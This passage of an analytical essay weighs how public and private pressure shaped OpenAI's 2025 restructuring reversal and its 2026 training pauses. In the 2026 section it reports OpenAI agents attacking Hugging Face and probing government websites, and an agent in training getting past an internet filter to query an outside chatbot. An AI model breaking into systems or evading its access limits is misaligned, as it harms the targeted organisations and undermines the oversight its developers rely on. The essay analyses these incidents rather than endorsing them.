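Jennings began her review on 9 October 2024, and her office describes it as a reaction to news of the plan. Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024) confirms this from her letter to OpenAI, in which she wrote that she was responding to reports. Press coverage therefore prompted at least part of the private pressure.

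She would almost certainly have learned of the plan anyway, since OpenAI published it that December. The early reports probably brought her review forward by about two months. That may have mattered, because she could question the plan before OpenAI had publicly committed to it. But OpenAI still announced the plan, so the first two months of official attention were not enough to change its mind.

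It is harder to tell what the letters of April 2025 added. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had been in dialogue with the two offices for "nearly a year", according to the San Mateo Daily Journal, so the talks were months old when the letters arrived. Value the Markets' *Ex-OpenAI workers ask California and Delaware AGs to block for-profit conversion* reports that Bonta's office had asked OpenAI for information late in 2024. Yet the reversal came 26 days after the first petition. The speed surprised Rose Chan Loui, an expert on nonprofit law at the University of California, Los Angeles. She said in 80,000 Hours' *Did OpenAI give up, or is this just a new trap?* that she thought the letters had made the attorneys general realise how many groups were concerned, but that it was "hard to know, not being in the room".

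The short delay deserves little weight, because the signatories timed their letter to influence a pending decision. Chan Loui and Wiblin also discussed explanations that don't involve the letter. The nonprofit's directors might have looked closely at the plan for the first time and disliked it, or investors might have wanted certainty. Even then, publicity could have contributed. Chan Loui thought the amount of critical writing had obliged the directors to ask executives hard questions.

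Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who helped to draft the second letter, believes that the campaign had a big impact but doubts that anyone will ever know how big. In *OpenAI*, an 80,000 Hours episode recorded in November 2025, he argued that public support had helped the attorneys general face a rich opponent, and that the campaigners had explained to them why dull questions of corporate control mattered if OpenAI succeeded in building very powerful AI. But he acknowledged that Jennings was already watching and had filed a brief in Musk's case around the time of the December announcement to make that clear.

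One small clue, from Whitmer, is that the final agreements refer to the "primacy" of OpenAI's mission, an unusual word that his coalition had used. Jennings's office says she had focused on the primacy of the safety mission since the start of her review, which would mean she had the idea before the campaign did. But the office wrote this a year later and could have borrowed the word by then. Either way, the clue concerns only the terms agreed in October, not the reversal in May.

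OpenAI's reversal did not give all its critics what they had asked for, so it cannot be explained simply as a concession to them. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen had argued that OpenAI should lose its nonprofit status and pay a separate charity for control of the business, according to The Markup (2025). OpenAI did not meet this demand, though his objections may have helped to draw official attention to the company.

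Musk's lawsuit may have influenced OpenAI's decision of May 2025 even though he later lost. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) reports that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026 and the judge dismissed his claims. OpenAI's lawyers had argued that he sued too late, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). The lawsuit's influence on the decision depends on how much OpenAI's directors feared the case at the time, which a victory a year later doesn't show.

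### How the answer changes with the question

Some invented probabilities show what is at stake. Leave Musk aside, and suppose that OpenAI had no chance of reversing without either the April letters or the official review, a 10% chance with the letters alone, a 50% chance with the review alone and an 80% chance with both. Removing the letters lowers the chance by 30 percentage points, and removing the review lowers it by 70. The Shapley shares are

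letters: ½(0.1 + 0.3) = 0.2

review: ½(0.5 + 0.7) = 0.6

If the two had worked independently, the chance with both would have been 1 − 0.9 × 0.5, or 55%. The other 25 percentage points come from the combination, which could happen if, for instance, the letters made the officials bolder.

These figures treat the review as separate from publicity. If the officials would never have acted without press coverage, removing all publicity would also remove the review, and the chance would fall from 80% to 0, a difference of 80 points. If they would have acted anyway, it would fall only to 50%, a difference of 30 points. The lower figure is closer to the truth, because OpenAI announced its own plan and Jennings had a legal duty to examine it.

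A dated document showing when either office first objected to the nonprofit's loss of control could help divide the credit. An objection before 9 April would suggest that the letters reinforced a demand OpenAI already faced. If the first objection came in late April and used the campaigners' arguments, the campaigners would deserve much more of the credit.

The terms that OpenAI accepted in October need separate treatment. Its promise in May was vague, and a follow-up letter from the campaign Not For Private Gain noted reports that OpenAI had not yet decided whether the nonprofit could dismiss the company's directors. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, Jennings had secured three terms by October: the nonprofit can appoint and remove those directors, the directors must consider only the mission on safety and security, and a committee of the nonprofit can halt a model's release.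 Jennings called the negotiation "long and intensive", and her office had hired its own lawyers and financial advisers for it.

Campaigners kept writing during those months, but they couldn't negotiate clauses through public letters. The closed talks probably deserve most of the credit for the enforceable terms, though the talks also covered matters that the campaigners hadn't raised. Asianet Newsable, relaying The Wall Street Journal, reports that Altman assured Bonta that OpenAI would stay in California. Whitmer considers the outcome far better than the December plan but worse than what the public should have had, because the nonprofit lost its exclusive claim on artificial general intelligence.

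### OpenAI's training pauses in 2026

OpenAI paused some of its work several times in the summer and autumn of 2026. It had just learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, its own tests had produced worrying results, employees had complained, and officials and reporters were asking questions. The dates help to separate these pressures.

| What OpenAI did | Date | What was already public |
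|---|---|---|
| Moved to contain the agents behind the attack | 20 July | The attack, which Hugging Face had disclosed on 16 July |
| Paused work on its model Astra that did not meet stricter controls | Announced 7 August | The attack |
| Paused some training of its latest models for two weeks | Announced 18 August | The attack and OpenAI's concerns about Astra |
| Stopped a training run in which an agent had evaded an internet filter | After an incident on 20 September | Probably nothing about this incident |
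| Paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | By 25 September | OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had probed government websites |

The containment is the easiest to explain. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August, dates it to the day the company found that its agents were probably responsible. Any company would want to stop its software from attacking another business, whether or not reporters knew. Publicity could still have helped if Hugging Face's disclosure led OpenAI to check its own agents.

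The August pauses had at least two causes inside the company. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of risk in its safety rules, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. OpenAI's agents had also just broken into another company. Either the finding or the break-in would have been a reason for stricter controls on its own. They may be redundant causes, in which case neither gets credit under the removal test. But OpenAI might also have treated the finding as a technicality if the break-in had not happened.

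Employees had warned executives about monitoring months earlier and been rebuffed, so their warnings were not enough on their own. The warnings could still have helped after the attack by giving managers a diagnosis and a list of fixes. One could check this by comparing the safeguards OpenAI adopted in August with those the employees had requested.

Official pressure is a more plausible cause of what happened in September than of the August pauses. Senator Josh Hawley opened his investigation of the breach in September, too late to have caused the pauses, although OpenAI might have expected an investigation. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, had begun looking at the leading labs before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*, an Axios report. That inquiry could have affected the August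 decisions if OpenAI knew about it.

The September incident is a better test of whether an incident can make a lab act without publicity. An agent in training got past a filter that limited its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Outsiders would have had little chance of noticing, whereas Hugging Face had noticed a break-in to its own systems. OpenAI stopped the run anyway. This counts against the idea that labs act on safety only when someone exposes them, but it is not a quiet success as defined here, because no person had to persuade the company. Including such cases would inflate the count of successes for private pressure.

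News reports disagree about what led to the wider pause. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, traced it to the chatbot incident. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer, and reported that the pause came only hours after OpenAI disclosed this. The second account suggests a larger role for publicity, but the short delay is almost no evidence of one, because OpenAI controlled both dates and a company that had already decided on a pause would want to announce it alongside the bad news.

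The pause also went well beyond the run that had failed. Stopping most work on the most capable models costs much more than stopping one run to deal with one fault, so outside pressure is more likely to have mattered. By then Jacob Coxon had resigned, employees at several labs were calling for a slowdown and Altman had publicly agreed that the industry should pace itself. A second escape within three months might have been enough by itself to cause the pause. With so many pressures favoring a pause, it would probably still have happened without the press coverage, but been shorter or narrower.

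### When one kind of pressure helps the other

Publicity can strengthen private pressure by showing insiders and officials that they have support. Coxon's posts emboldened colleagues who already agreed with him, and news reports prompted Jennings to write to OpenAI. Publicity can also create private channels that outlast the dispute. Under the October 2025 agreements, the attorneys general meet the nonprofit's board twice a year and senior staff four times a year, and OpenAI must give them 21 days' notice of changes that might weaken their oversight.

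Harsh critics can also make moderate ones more welcome, which researchers call the radical flank effect. *Extending Nonmarket Strategy*, a 2016 paper by Baron, Neale and Rao, studies this effect among activists who pressure companies directly instead of lobbying governments. Baron and Diermeier's rule, which weighs the cost of conceding against the promised reward and threatened harm, shows how the effect could work. Suppose a moderate group's request would cost a lab 5, and the group can offer praise worth 1 and threaten harm worth 3. The lab refuses, because 4 is less than 5. A harsher group then starts a campaign that will cost the lab 6. If a deal with the moderates would win over enough people to halve that cost, conceding saves the lab another 3, which raises the total to 7, and the lab accepts.

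If the harsh campaign would continue at full strength after the deal, the total stays at 4, so the lab still refuses. The moderates gain only if dealing with them takes some support away from the harsh campaign.

OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter its lawyers sent to Bonta ten days after the reversal, contains evidence for and against the radical flank effect. OpenAI accused Musk of a campaign of harassment and wrote that, especially in the face of such detractors, it had "increased its direct engagement with nonprofit organizations" and set up a commission of respected leaders to advise it. The effect predicts this, but a company under investigation has good reason to publicize its friendly relations, and meeting moderates does not mean granting their requests.

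In the same letter, OpenAI dismissed the petitioners' legal arguments as echoing those of "competitors who stand to gain from its downfall". The petitioners were nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations, but Musk's lawsuit made it easier for OpenAI to treat them as his allies. Harsh critics can therefore discredit moderate ones when both make similar arguments.

Hostility may also make labs and their critics less willing to talk privately. The Future of Life Institute's *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics* (2025), a podcast episode with Tyler Johnston, covers the subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) that OpenAI served on nonprofit critics. People who have received a subpoena are less likely to speak frankly to the company that sent it. The subpoenas show that relations were hostile, but not that public criticism caused the hostility, because OpenAI could have had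 legitimate legal reasons for sending them.

OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and Wang is stronger evidence. It came after a news story prompted the company to search for a leak. Whatever its motives, OpenAI removed people who had passed concerns between its researchers and outsiders, and it may have frightened those who stayed. But the story exposed a technical secret, so a public complaint about safety might not have had the same result.

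Critics risk more when the lab can shut them out. Bonta and Jennings could demand information whether or not OpenAI liked them, so a public fight did not threaten their access. An outside adviser could lose future invitations, and an employee could lose their job. When a lab stops inviting an adviser, nobody announces it, and nobody can count the advice the lab would have taken the following year.
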